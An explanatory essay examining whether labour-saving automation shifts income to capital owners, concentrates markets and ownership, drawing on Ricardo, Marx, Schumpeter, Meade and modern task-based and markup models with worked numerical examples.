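# Does Automation Concentrate Capital? Labour-Saving Technology, Monopoly and the Case for Taxing the Gains

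## What the claim says and where it came from

Labour-saving technology is any change of method that lets people produce the same output with less human work. Usually machines take over tasks that workers used to do, as with power looms, combine harvesters, industrial robots and software that answers customers' letters. Such technology tends to make a society richer in total, but economists have disagreed for two centuries about who gets the gains. One long-standing answer is that they go to the owners of capital, meaning the machines, buildings, software and land used in production. The full claim is that automation moves income from workers to owners, lets a few large firms dominate markets and leaves ownership in fewer hands. Many who hold it conclude that governments should tax the gains and share them out.

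The worry that automation concentrates capital is old and still current. Pope Leo XIV wrote in his 2026 encyclical that "Income from capital risks replacing income from labor", and econjared quoted the line with approval in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*

### Three steps that can come apart

The claim combines three changes. First, workers receive a smaller share of the economy's income and owners of capital receive a larger one. Second, the largest firms in an industry make a larger share of its sales. Third, the richest people hold a larger share of wealth or of company stock.

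Any of these can happen without the others. If a thousand family farms all buy harvesters and dismiss their hired hands, wages fall as a share of farm income, but the same thousand families still own the land and no farm has grown at its neighbours' expense. If two supermarket chains merge but keep every cashier, wage and price as they were, sales become more concentrated while the split of income between workers and owners stays the same. The merged chain can still have millions of owners if pension funds hold its shares on behalf of retired people. Conversely, one family might own two hundred small businesses in different trades, so that ownership is concentrated even though each business has only a small share of its market.

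So evidence for one step is not evidence for the others. A falling wage share does not prove monopoly, and a large company can have many owners.

"Monopoly" needs similar care. Schumpeter (1950), in *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy*, pointed out that the word literally means "Single Seller", and that on a loose enough reading every grocer is one, since nobody else sells quite the same goods in quite the same place. Economists who study large firms usually mean something weaker, market power, which is the ability to hold a price above the competitive level without losing all one's customers. Market power comes in degrees, and American courts reserve "monopoly power" for a large and lasting amount of it, according to a 2008 report that the US Department of Justice later withdrew. The report quotes Judge Learned Hand's much-cited yardstick from a case against the aluminium producer Alcoa,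 that 90% of a market is enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64% is doubtful, and 33% is not enough. A firm with a third of its market may therefore have considerable market power while falling well short of a monopoly in law.

### Shares, profits and markups

The labour share is the part of a firm's or an economy's income that pays for work, including benefits such as pensions and health insurance. The rest is the capital share. In the second quarter of 2026, the labour share for American business outside farming was 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

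That remainder combines depreciation, a normal return on capital and pure profit. Suppose a firm has £100 of value added, which is its sales minus the materials and services it buys in. It pays £60 to its workers and needs £11 for depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Its investors have put in £400 and, given the risk, would have taken their money elsewhere for less than 5%, so £20 is the normal return, the least that keeps their capital in place. The last £9 is pure profit, or rent, which is income above what was needed to attract the capital. It might come from market power or from owning something scarce. A rising capital share can therefore mean that firms use more machinery, all of it earning a normal return, or that they use the same machinery and charge customers more.

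The markup is the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. A price of £11 on a unit that costs £10 to make is a markup of 1.1. A short equation connects it to the labour share. The version here comes from Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, who trace the emphasis on firms' power over prices back to the Polish economist Michał Kalecki in 1938:

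**labour share = labour's output elasticity ÷ markup**

Labour's output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more labour and changes nothing else. If a firm makes one more unit by hiring, the marginal cost of that unit is the wage divided by what an extra hour of work produces. So the wage equals marginal cost times the output of an extra hour. Multiplying both sides by hours worked and dividing by the value of output shows that the wage bill's share of income equals the elasticity times marginal cost over price. Since the markup is price over marginal cost, this share is the elasticity divided by the markup.

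With an elasticity of 0.66 and a markup of 1.1, the labour share is 60%. Raising the markup to 1.2 lowers the share to 55%. Automation lowers the elasticity, the top of the fraction, because an extra hour of work matters less to output when machines take over tasks. If the elasticity falls to 0.605 and the markup stays at 1.1, the labour share is also 55%. If doubling both labour and capital exactly doubles output, as in the production function that Autor and colleagues use, we can also work out how the rest of the income is divided.

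| | Elasticity | Markup | Labour share | Depreciation and normal return | Pure profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.66 | 1.1 | 60% | 31% | 9% |
| More market power | 0.66 | 1.2 | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| More automation | 0.605 | 1.1 | 55% | 36% | 9% |

The labour share falls by five points in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at capital income. Market power reduces the ordinary return on capital as well as wages, and the whole gain goes to pure profit. In the automation row, pure profit doesn't change, and the extra income pays for a larger stock of machines.

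The two can also happen together, since a firm that automates and keeps its price unchanged lowers its costs and so raises its markup. The equation also assumes that firms take the going wage as given. An employer with few rivals for its workers can pay them less than they add to its revenue, which pushes the labour share below what the fraction implies. *Do Temporary Workers Face Higher Wage Markdowns?* (2025) examines both markups and employers' power over wages in Indian car manufacturing. For temporary blue-collar workers, a 10% rise in markups went with a labour share 3.5% lower, while a 10% rise in employers' power over wages went with one 15% lower. For permanent workers, the figures were 2% and 20%. The study covers one industry in one country, but it is a reason not to attribute every fall in the labour share to automation or markups. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis,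 2024), a review of the research, discusses changes in labour and capital markets alongside technology and product markets.

Firm size is also an unreliable guide to markups. Large firms often have low labour shares, possibly because they charge more over cost. *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025) proposes instead that large firms choose techniques that need less labour, so their labour shares would be lower even with no markup. In the equation, the difference between large and small firms would then come from the elasticity.

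### Machinery and wages

The English economist David Ricardo at first defended machinery. Krugman (2026) recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills* that Ricardo dismissed fears for workers when he testified before Parliament in 1819. Two years later, Ricardo retracted this view in a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

Ricardo had earlier reasoned that a stocking maker who needs fewer hands still has his capital, so he will put it into some other trade and hire people there. Meanwhile, competition brings down the price of stockings, and everyone gains as a customer. Ricardo now saw that he had wrongly assumed that whenever a country's net income (profits and rents) went up, its gross income, which also has to support the workers, went up too. He built an example to show that net income can rise without gross income rising.

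A capitalist who both farms and manufactures necessities has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessities to support his workers for the year. They produce £15,000 of goods. He sets aside £13,000 for next year's wages and consumes the other £2,000, which is a 10% profit on his capital. One year he has half his workers build a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of goods. He consumes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages.

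The capitalist still has £20,000, made up of £7,000 of buildings, a £7,500 machine and £5,500 of provisions, and if the machine works as he expects he will keep earning his £2,000. But the fund for wages has shrunk from £13,000 to £5,500, and the people whom the missing £7,500 used to employ have no work. Annual output has halved to £7,500, which gives the capitalist no reason to object because his profit is unchanged. The workers' share of this smaller output is 73%, down from 87%.

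The example depends on the strong assumptions that wages come out of a stock the employer has saved in advance, that the machine uses up part of that stock, and that it all happens at once. Ricardo relaxed these assumptions himself. He wrote that inventions arrive gradually and mostly affect how new savings are used, rather than pulling existing capital out of use, and that cheaper goods let capitalists save more and so hire more. He still expected the demand for labour to grow more slowly than capital. He also gave a second case, in which output need not fall. A farmer with a hundred men finds that he would get a larger crop if he fed horses with the food that now supports fifty of the men. Those fifty lose their jobs unless the extra produce is large enough to employ them as well.

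Later economists dropped the fixed stock of wages but kept the conclusion. Krugman restates it as "capital-biased technological change", which, other things equal, lowers the demand for labour and raises the demand for capital, and can push wages down while national income grows. Economists still dispute whether it describes Ricardo's Britain, partly because the data are sparse.

Ricardo's chapter supports only the income step. His example involves a single capitalist, and his reasoning about firms runs against the claim. He held that an inventor makes great profits only until competitors copy the machine and the price falls to the cost of production. He also argued against discouraging machinery, because a country that did so would drive its capital abroad and lose all the employment that capital provided, rather than only some of it.

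Half a century later, Karl Marx took up the shrinking wage fund and made it a law of growth. In *Capital*, he divides an employer's outlay into constant capital, which buys equipment and raw materials, and variable capital, which pays wages. As productivity rises, the share spent on wages falls. In his illustration, a capital of £6,000, half of it wages, grows to £18,000, of which only a fifth is wages. The wage bill rises from £3,000 to £3,600, so capital has to triple to raise the demand for labour by 20%.

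This supports the income step less than it appears to, because Marx measured wages as a share of outlay, including raw materials. If a mill spins ten times as much cotton per worker, wages become a much smaller share of its outlay even if wages and profits divide its value added exactly as before. The labour share falls only if profits also grow faster than wages.

### Large firms and their rivals

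Marx's more original contribution concerns firms, but his terms can mislead a modern reader. By "concentration" he meant that each capitalist reinvests profits and so commands more machinery and workers. This growth is limited because individual capitals taken together cannot grow faster than the wealth of the whole society. It is also counteracted when heirs divide fortunes and parts of old capitals split off to become new ones, so the number of capitalists may well rise. By "centralisation" he meant that large capitals absorb small ones, or several merge. This can happen much faster because it only requires rearranging existing wealth. What statisticians now call sales concentration is closer to Marx's centralisation than to his concentration.

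Marx named two levers that bring capital into fewer hands, competition and credit. Firms compete by lowering prices, which depends on productivity, and productivity depends on scale, so "the larger capitals beat the smaller". The minimum sum needed to start a business also keeps rising. Through credit, banks and financiers gather money scattered across society and put it at the disposal of a few enterprises. Marx remarked that without joint-stock companies the world would still be waiting for railways. In any one industry, the process would reach its limit when all the capitals had merged into one.

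Marx admitted that he could not develop the laws of centralisation in this chapter and would give only a brief hint. As a result, his account has gaps. He treated the advantages of size as if they never ran out, though a firm can also grow too large to manage well, and he had no measure of whether merging outpaces splitting. His argument supports the sales step only if larger firms can keep producing at lower cost. It gives much less support to the ownership step, as the railway example shows. In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx describes how stock companies made possible enterprises too large for individual capitals. Such a company pools many people's money under one management, which centralises control over production but may leave ownership as scattered as before.

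Schumpeter agreed with Marx that capitalism constantly changes and that large firms often have better methods, but he drew a very different conclusion. He thought economists who focus on a few big firms and their pricing miss the competition that matters, which comes from new products, techniques and kinds of organisation, and threatens a firm's existence rather than its margins. He called this process "Creative Destruction". In retailing, for example, neighbourhood shops may tacitly agree to keep prices high for years, but department stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets put them out of business, rather than another shop of the same kind. Often the mere threat of such competition is enough to make a lone seller behave competitively.

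Schumpeter therefore thought that monopolies very rarely last for decades without government support. He considered short-lived monopolies common and useful, because the chance of a very large profit draws capital into untried ventures. Many of these ventures fail. In the prosperous 1920s, he wrote, about half of American corporations made losses, no profit, or too little profit to have justified the effort had anyone foreseen it. Adding up only the survivors' earnings therefore overstates pure profit, because part of those earnings is the return investors required for the risk of backing a venture that fails. Schumpeter also argued that a monopolist may charge less than many small competitors would if its methods are good enough.

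Schumpeter limited how far his argument counts against the sales step. He conceded that some restrictive practices are plainly harmful and that an all-embracing cartel might stop progress altogether. He said he had made a case only against indiscriminate "trust-busting", not against regulation. He also allowed an exception for a spectacularly superior device that its owner can lease out, such as shoe machinery, where patents or business tactics can secure a monopoly. A company that rents indispensable machines to many industries would fall under this exception. Above all, he assumed that newcomers with a better idea can enter the market. The argument loses most of its force where the dominant firm also owns the next technology or can buy whoever invents it.

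Even if dominant firms are always replaced eventually, that shows only that their dominance isn't permanent. Department stores may ruin corner shops, and supermarkets may then ruin department stores, while the labour share falls each time. The same few investors may have held shares in each winner.

### Who owns the machines

The British economist James Meade focused on ownership in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He argued that to use labour efficiently, an economy should set the wage at what one more worker would add to output, but what people have to live on depends on output per head. Automation could greatly increase output per head while an additional worker adds little, and the efficient wage would then leave most of the income with property owners. Meade called this "possible, though not certain".

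How much it matters depends on who the owners are. In Britain in 1960 the wealthiest 5% of people held 75% of personal property. They received an even larger part of the income from it, 92% in 1959, since big fortunes earned higher returns than small ones. Meade wrote the effect on incomes as a formula. Let q be the part of all personal income that comes from work. Let p be the part of property income, and l the part of earnings, that goes to the 5% of people with the highest incomes. Their part of total income is then

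**i = p(1 − q) + lq**

He estimated p at 66% and l at 17%. His p is below 92% because the people with the highest incomes are not quite the same as the largest owners. With q at 85%, the top 5% receive 24% of all income. If automation cuts q to 75% and nothing else changes, they receive 29%.

The formula also shows when the income step would not increase inequality. If everyone owned the same amount of property, p for the top 5% would be 5%. The same fall in q would then lower their share of total income from about 15% to 14%, because earnings would be more unequally distributed than property income and would make up less of the total.

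Meade's calculation holds ownership fixed, so it cannot establish the ownership step, that property itself becomes concentrated in fewer hands. He argued for that step separately, by looking at how fast fortunes grow. A fortune's yearly growth rate is the amount its owner saves that year, from earnings and property income together, divided by the size of the fortune. High returns on large fortunes widen the gap between large and small fortunes, while earnings narrow it because they are larger relative to a small fortune.

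In an invented example, a household earns £1,000 a year, owns £2,000 of property that yields 3%, and saves 5% of its income, so its property grows by 2.65% a year. A rich household earns £10,000, owns £1 million that yields 6%, and saves 30%, so its property grows by 2.1%, and the relative gap between them slowly narrows. If automation halves both households' earnings and their saving rates stay the same, the growth rates become 1.4% and 1.95%, and the gap widens. A fall in earnings can therefore concentrate ownership, but only for some combinations of saving rates and returns. Meade listed both forces that widen the gap and forces that narrow it. Marriage between rich and poor, for example, would break up estates if it happened more often. Fifty years after Meade, Thomas Piketty returned to the same question with far more data.

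In the worst case, Meade foresaw a small class of immensely rich owners and a mass of people competing for work as their butlers, footmen and kitchen maids. He called this the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise" and found it hideous. He considered four ways to avoid it. Minimum wages, whether set by unions or by law, would protect some workers but price others out of a job. Taxing high incomes to top up low ones would avoid that problem, but in a highly automated economy it would need rates steep enough to discourage work, saving and risk-taking. It would also leave the distribution of property unchanged, and Meade thought great inequality of property bad in itself because only people with property can afford to refuse an employer or an official. He therefore asked economists to look harder at the other two options, which were to spread private property widely among citizens and to have the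 state own more of it on everyone's behalf. He implored readers not to object to the taxes involved by saying "It can't be done," and pointed out that Sweden already had progressive taxes on capital gains, personal wealth, gifts and bequests.

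## Economy-wide models: when automation lowers labour's share

Meade thought it possible but not certain that automation would reduce the labour share, the part of income that comes from work. Economists now usually study the question with a production function, an equation that gives an economy's output for any amounts of capital, K, and labour, L. They apply it to two changes that people often group together as automation. In the first, an economy installs more machines of the kinds it already has, as when a builder buys a second digger. In the second, machines become able to do work that only people could do before. The two changes affect the labour share differently, and applying results about one to the other causes much confusion.

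### More machines of the same kind

What more machinery does to the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the rental price of machines, firms raise the amount of capital per worker by σ%. Capital and labour are gross substitutes when σ is above one and gross complements when it is below one. The standard production function with a constant σ is

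**Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

where Y is output and a, a number between zero and one, sets the weight on capital. In competitive markets, firms add capital until one more unit produces just enough to cover its rental price, and they hire until one more hour produces just enough to cover the wage. Differentiating the function gives a rental price of a(Y/K)^(1/σ) and a wage of (1−a)(Y/L)^(1/σ). Multiplying the rental price by K and the wage by L gives the two incomes. Dividing one by the other makes output cancel:

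**capital income ÷ labour income = [a/(1−a)] × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)**

Suppose capital starts with 40% of income, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is two-thirds, and capital per worker then doubles. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio halves to one-third and capital's share falls to 25%. If σ is 2, the exponent is ½, so the ratio rises by 41% and capital's share increases to about 49%.

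| σ | Capital share after K/L doubles | Rental price of a machine | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | −61% | +25% | +56% |
| 1 | 40% | −34% | +32% | +32% |
| 2 | 49% | −18% | +36% | +17% |

The difference comes from the rental price. There are twice as many machines in each row, but when σ is 0.5 each one earns 61% less, so together they earn less than before. When σ is 2, each earns only 18% less, so together they earn more.

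The wage rises in every row, including the one where labour's share falls. *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages* (Acemoglu, 2025) proves more generally that with competition, constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output) and a fixed technology, more capital never lowers the wage. So accumulation by itself can reduce labour's share only if σ is above one, and even then workers earn more than before.

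### Machines that take over tasks

The formula treats the weight a as fixed, but automation changes it. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, therefore model production as a set of tasks. Making a shirt requires tasks such as design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales, each done by either people or capital. They rank the tasks by how much better people are at them than capital. Capital can do the tasks below some threshold more cheaply, while only people can do those above it. Automation raises the threshold.

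Suppose a product sells for £100 and requires ten tasks in fixed amounts. Workers do six of the tasks, at £10 in wages per task. Machines do the other four, which no person could do, at £10 in rental per task. Labour's share is therefore 60%. Firms cannot use more of one task to make up for less of another, so σ is zero, its lowest possible value.

Engineers now develop a machine that does one of the six human tasks for £8. People are left with five tasks, which is the displacement effect. But each unit also needs less human work, so the same workforce can make 20% more units. This productivity effect raises demand for workers in the remaining five tasks. If firms can rent as many machines as they like at the old prices, the machines cost £48 per unit. Competition leaves no pure profit, so the other £52 goes to workers, or £10.40 per task. With the price of the product unchanged, real wages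 rise by 4%, while labour's share falls from 60% to 52%.

Automation can therefore lower the labour share even when σ is below one. A low σ means that spending on a task falls little, or even rises, when the task becomes more expensive relative to others. It doesn't affect who receives the money once a machine takes over the task from a person. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation lowers the labour share of the industry that automates, whatever the value of σ.

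Wages are less certain, because the economy in the example needs 44% more machine services than before, which may push up rental prices. The next table shows what workers get if all rentals rise by 10%, and what happens if the new machine is much better and costs £5 instead of £8.

| New machine | Rental prices | Wage per task | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 | unchanged | £10.40 | 52.0% |
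| £8 | up 10% | £9.44 | 47.2% |
| £5 | unchanged | £11.00 | 55.0% |
| £5 | up 10% | £10.10 | 50.5% |

When rentals rise, the mediocre machine cuts the wage by almost 6%, and firms still prefer it because it costs £8.80, compared with £9.44 for a worker. The excellent machine leaves workers slightly better off than before. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore argue that the threat to wages comes less from brilliant inventions than from "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which replace people but save little money. The same reasoning suggests that automation does more for wages where labour is scarce and expensive, because each replaced hour then saves more.

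Much of the disagreement about average wages concerns how readily the supply of capital expands. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, find that automation may reduce wages in a version of their model with a fixed amount of capital. But in *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) show, under assumptions they consider plausible, that new technology will raise average wages if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they appear to have done in the data. Particular groups of workers can still lose when the average rises.

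Labour's share has not shrunk continuously since the first power looms, as it would have if technology only displaced people. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain this by including in their model new tasks in which people have the advantage, such as programming or maintaining complicated equipment. In the model, these tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour. Both displacement and new tasks affected American workers in the nineteenth century. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. But activity moved from farms to industry, which paid out a larger share of its income in wages, and labour's share within industry rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890 as factories and offices created new jobs.

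They also tried to measure the balance since the Second World War. For each American industry, they took the change in the labour share and subtracted the part that changes in wages and capital costs could explain, assuming σ was 0.8. They counted a remaining fall as displacement and a remaining rise as the effect of new tasks. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%.

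This method infers automation from what is left over, so it can mistake other changes for displacement. A rise in markups, for example, also lowers an industry's labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this problem, but they find that the measured shift against labour was larger in industries with more robots, more routine jobs or more automated equipment. Automation therefore probably accounts for some of the shift, but the correlation cannot show that it accounts for all of it.

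### Does a lower labour share raise wages?

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further and argue that further automation would raise the average wage in today's rich economies because it would lower the labour share. The wage is the labour share times output per worker. With constant returns, output per worker depends only on capital per worker, k, and on the technique in use, which they index by the labour share it produces, λ:

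**wage = λ × y(k, λ)**

A more automated technique gives workers a smaller share of output, but if it is more productive, the output is larger. The labour share that maximises the wage depends only on k. Automation raises wages when the labour share is above that level and lowers them when it is below. Autor and Kausik fit a constant-elasticity production function to data from the United States, Japan and ten European countries, and conclude that the labour share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve. They estimate that a 1% fall in the American labour share would raise the wage by about 2.4%, and they attribute 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share.

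The theorem is sound, but it follows almost immediately from the definition of the labour share and doesn't by itself establish where the wage peaks. That number comes from the fitted function, and it has a serious problem because it depends on the units used to measure capital. This is easiest to see when σ equals one. Output per hour is then A × k^(1−λ), where A is the general level of productivity, and the wage is highest when λ equals 1 divided by the natural logarithm of k. In an economy with $200 of capital for every hour worked, k is 200 if capital is measured in dollars, and the wage peaks at a labour share of 19%. If the same capital is measured in hundreds of dollars, k is 2 and the formula gives 144%, which means that wages would keep rising until labour received everything.

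The contradiction arises because the calculation changes λ while holding A fixed, and the meaning of a fixed A depends on the units of k. Autor and Kausik estimate σ to be below one (0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries), but their formula for the effect on wages still contains the logarithm of k, so its result still depends on those units. Their estimates for the twelve countries are therefore weak evidence that automation would raise wages. The task model avoids this problem because it compares the cost of having a person or a machine do the same task, which does not depend on the units of capital.

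The other assumptions matter too. Firms choose techniques for profit, so automation need not stop at the labour share that is best for workers. Technique may also respond to the supply of capital. Acemoglu shows that when capital becomes more abundant, technology developers have reason to automate more. If this response is strong enough, the wage falls, even though more capital would have raised it under a fixed technology. In his growth model based on this idea, wages still rise in the long run, but a higher saving rate lowers them at first and can slow their later growth.

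Competition is the most important assumption here. Autor and Kausik themselves would expect wages to fall too if market power lowered the labour share, because no gain in output would make up for the smaller share.

### How easily capital has replaced labour

σ is hard to estimate because wages and machines per worker both rise over several decades, and the cause is unclear. Firms may be replacing workers who have become expensive, or new inventions may have both led firms to buy machines and raised wages. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data on output, inputs and their prices over time are not enough to distinguish these explanations, as Oberfield and Raval (2021) recount in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*. To estimate σ, a researcher needs a change in wages or capital costs that was not caused by a change in technology.

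Karabarbounis and Neiman's *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2013) compared long-run trends across up to 59 countries between 1975 and 2012. As computers improved, the price of investment goods fell relative to consumer goods, but by different amounts in different countries. The labour share of companies' income tended to fall most where this relative price fell fastest. That pattern implies a σ above one, since firms must have bought so much extra equipment that they spent more on it in total despite the lower price. The paper's preferred estimate is about 1.25, at which the 25% worldwide fall in the relative price of investment goods explains about half of a five-point fall in the labour share.

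They tested rising markups as an alternative explanation and found that allowing for them hardly changed σ. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used labour shares for whole economies instead of the corporate sector. They have a reason to prefer corporate data, which don't require guessing how much of a shopkeeper's income is wages and how much is profit, but a conclusion about whole economies would be safer if it did not depend on that choice. Glover and Short (2019) put σ near or below one and concluded that growth in capital per worker cannot explain the worldwide decline.

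Oberfield and Raval compared how much capital and labour American factories used in places with different wages. High local wages might reflect better local technology, so they relied on wage differences they could trace to other causes, such as a pleasant climate that draws people to an area. They found that individual plants had a σ of only 0.3 to 0.5.

An industry can substitute more than any of its plants, though. When wages rise, plants that rely on machines gain a cost advantage and take sales from plants that rely on people. In the simplest version of their model, the elasticity for all plants together is

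**σ for the whole = (1 − χ) × σ within plants + χ × ε**

where ε measures how strongly customers respond to prices and χ how much plants differ in their use of capital. If σ within plants is 0.4, ε is 4 and χ is 0.05, the whole has a σ of 0.58, and about a third of that comes from customers switching between plants. Oberfield and Raval's actual estimate for American manufacturing is 0.5 to 0.7, with reallocation again contributing about a third.

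Reviews of the wider literature mostly agree with the lower figures. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) analysed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. It put the long-run σ for the American economy between 0.45 and 0.87, and found that the studies disagreed mainly because they made different assumptions about technical change. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Correcting for publication bias and two choices of method lowered the average from 0.9 to 0.3. One of those choices was to use differences between countries, as Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate does.

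The last column shows how much these differences matter. The figures are capital's share after capital per worker doubles, calculated with the formula from the start of this section and again assuming a starting share of 40%.

| Estimate | Evidence | σ | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | Investment prices across countries | 1.25 | 43% |
| Oberfield and Raval | American manufacturing plants | 0.5 to 0.7 | 25% to 33% |
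| Knoblach and colleagues | 77 studies of the United States | 0.45 to 0.87 | 22% to 38% |
| Gechert and colleagues | 121 studies, corrected | 0.3 | 12% |

On balance, the evidence favours a σ below one, at least for the United States. If so, adding ordinary capital has tended to raise labour's share, and something else must have lowered it. Oberfield and Raval calculate that technical change biased against labour took 20 points off labour's share in American manufacturing between 1970 and 2010, with the effect accelerating after 2000. Labour costs rose relative to capital costs, but this offset only part of the loss. "Biased technical change" here includes automation, but also offshoring and anything else that makes firms want fewer workers at given prices.

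### Why AI may differ from earlier machines

These estimates describe past machines, most of which needed people to run them. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give the example of hammers, which lose value when there are not enough hands to use them. AI could make capital less dependent on labour. If software can supervise other software, and robots can build and maintain robots, then new capital can do some of the work that people would otherwise do to run it, and its return falls more slowly as it accumulates. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will make it easier to substitute capital for labour in this way, but stresses that a rising capital share is very different from one that reaches 100%.

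The estimates are also of little use for predicting the effects of a large change in what machines can do. A study that compares factories in high-wage and low-wage towns measures how firms choose among existing techniques. Oberfield and Raval consider what happens if higher wages also lead to new techniques, and find that the elasticity, σ, then lies between their main estimate and one. But AI might extend the range of automated tasks whatever happens to wages, and labour's share could then fall even if σ stayed low.

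A low σ does protect workers in another way. Suppose that in the ten-task example machines still do five tasks, but improve until all five together cost £10 instead of £48. Workers now receive £90 of every £100, or £18 per task, because their five tasks have become the bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti call such bottlenecks "weak links". In their model the elasticity of substitution among tasks is well below one, so even after machines have taken over most tasks, output is limited by what people still do, and growth accelerates only slowly. AI therefore lowers the labour share when it takes over another task, but raises it when it gets cheaper at tasks that machines already do, provided that people are still needed for some others.

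Wages could still rise if AI and labour are gross substitutes. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) treats AI as a kind of capital separate from ordinary buildings and equipment. With ordinary capital and working hours held fixed, more AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above one, but lowers the wage only if that elasticity is above about three. Yango sets it at two, so a 10% increase in AI capital raises output by 1.4% and the wage by 0.35%, and lowers the labour share from 53% to about 52.5%. The elasticity of two is an assumption, and older estimates of σ can't be used to determine whether the true figure for AI is above three because they concern capital as a whole.

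### What competition leaves out

In the ten-task example, the labour share fell by eight points, all of which paid for the new machine, although no firm had any power over its price. A fall in the labour share therefore does not by itself imply monopoly. But a competitive model that reproduces the fall cannot rule monopoly out either, because it assumes that prices equal marginal cost.

How a fall in labour's share affects people's welfare depends heavily on its cause. Karabarbounis and Neiman include markups in their model and compare two changes that lower the labour share by the same amount. The average household gains a great deal if the cause is cheaper investment goods, but loses slightly if it is higher markups. Their calculation treats all households as one, so it cannot show which households gain and which lose.

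Constant returns also make the size of firms irrelevant. If doubling a factory's workers and machines exactly doubles its output, one factory with a thousand machines produces as much as a thousand factories with one machine each, at the same cost. A model can show whether automation favours large producers only if it includes some cost or advantage that changes with size.

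## Models of firms: why automation can favour large producers

Wage costs mostly rise with output. A bakery that doubles its output needs roughly twice as many hours of work, so the labour per loaf stays about the same. Automation replaces part of the wage bill with costs that barely depend on output, such as writing software, redesigning the production line and fitting machines into it. A large firm can spread these costs over more units. This is an economy of scale, which the assumption of constant returns rules out.

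### Spreading a fixed cost

Suppose every firm in an industry spends £10 on each unit, £6 on wages and £4 on materials. An automated line cuts this to £7: £1.50 for wages, £1.50 for robots and £4 for materials. The robots count as a running cost because a firm needs more of them as it produces more. Setting up and maintaining the system costs another £3 million a year, whatever the output.

Automation saves £3 a unit, so it is profitable for any firm that makes more than 1 million units a year. A firm making 5 million saves £15 million and gains £12 million after the £3 million fixed cost. A firm making 500,000 would save only £1.5 million and lose £1.5 million overall, so it keeps its workers.

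Before automation, the large firm's size gave it no cost advantage. Now, if the product sells for £11, the large firm can cut its price to £9.50, which is less than the small firm spends on each unit. Even if this brings in no new customers, the large firm's profit rises from £5 million to £9.5 million.

What happens next depends on which part of the technology gets cheaper. The table shows each firm's yearly gain from replacing the old method with automation, if its output stays the same.

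| Cost of automated production | Break-even output | Gain at 5 million units | Gain at 500,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| £7 a unit plus £3 million | 1,000,000 | £12 million | −£1.5 million |
| £6 a unit plus £3 million | 750,000 | £17 million | −£1 million |
| £7 a unit plus £1 million | 333,000 | £14 million | £0.5 million |

In the middle row, cheaper robots give the large firm another £5 million and more room to cut prices, while the small firm still can't afford to automate. In the bottom row, a lower set-up cost lets the small firm automate too. Its total cost is then £9 a unit, so it can match the price of £9.50. The large firm's cost is still lower, at £7.20 a unit, but its advantage has shrunk from £2.40 to £1.80.

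Cheaper automation raises concentration by helping existing users expand, but lowers it by helping new users catch up. The net effect can change over time. In Firooz, Liu and Wang's model in *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, falling robot prices can raise concentration at first and reduce it once robots are widespread.

### A fixed cost for every task

In *Not a Typical Firm*, Hubmer and Restrepo (2023) model firms that decide separately for each task whether to automate it. In their example, a carmaker that wants to automate welding has to buy robots and also pay engineers to reorganise the plant, redesign some products and program the machines. It pays for this engineering work once for each process it automates, however many cars it makes, and can reuse the software in its other factories.

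In the model, more productive firms are also larger. When capital gets cheaper, they automate more tasks, which lowers their costs and their labour shares and lets them take sales from other firms. The typical firm automates nothing new, but it still has to pay the higher wages caused by productivity gains elsewhere. It can't easily offset this by doing more of the tasks its machines already do, so its labour share rises. An industry's labour share can therefore fall while the typical firm's stays the same or rises. This is roughly what happened in American manufacturing between 1982 and 2012, when labour's share fell by 20 percentage points overall but rose by 3 at the median firm.

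Hubmer and Restrepo set the fixed cost to match an American survey in which the largest 1% of firms in an industry were 1.71 times as likely to use automation as firms just above the middle. They then chose the fall in capital prices, and how far it favoured newly automated tasks, to reproduce the 20-point drop. The rise in concentration is therefore a better test of the model than the drop, because they did not fit the model to it. In the model, the largest firms' share of sales rose by 11%, compared with 15% in the data. When they removed the fixed cost, that share fell by 2%, and the median firm's labour share fell by as much as the industry's.

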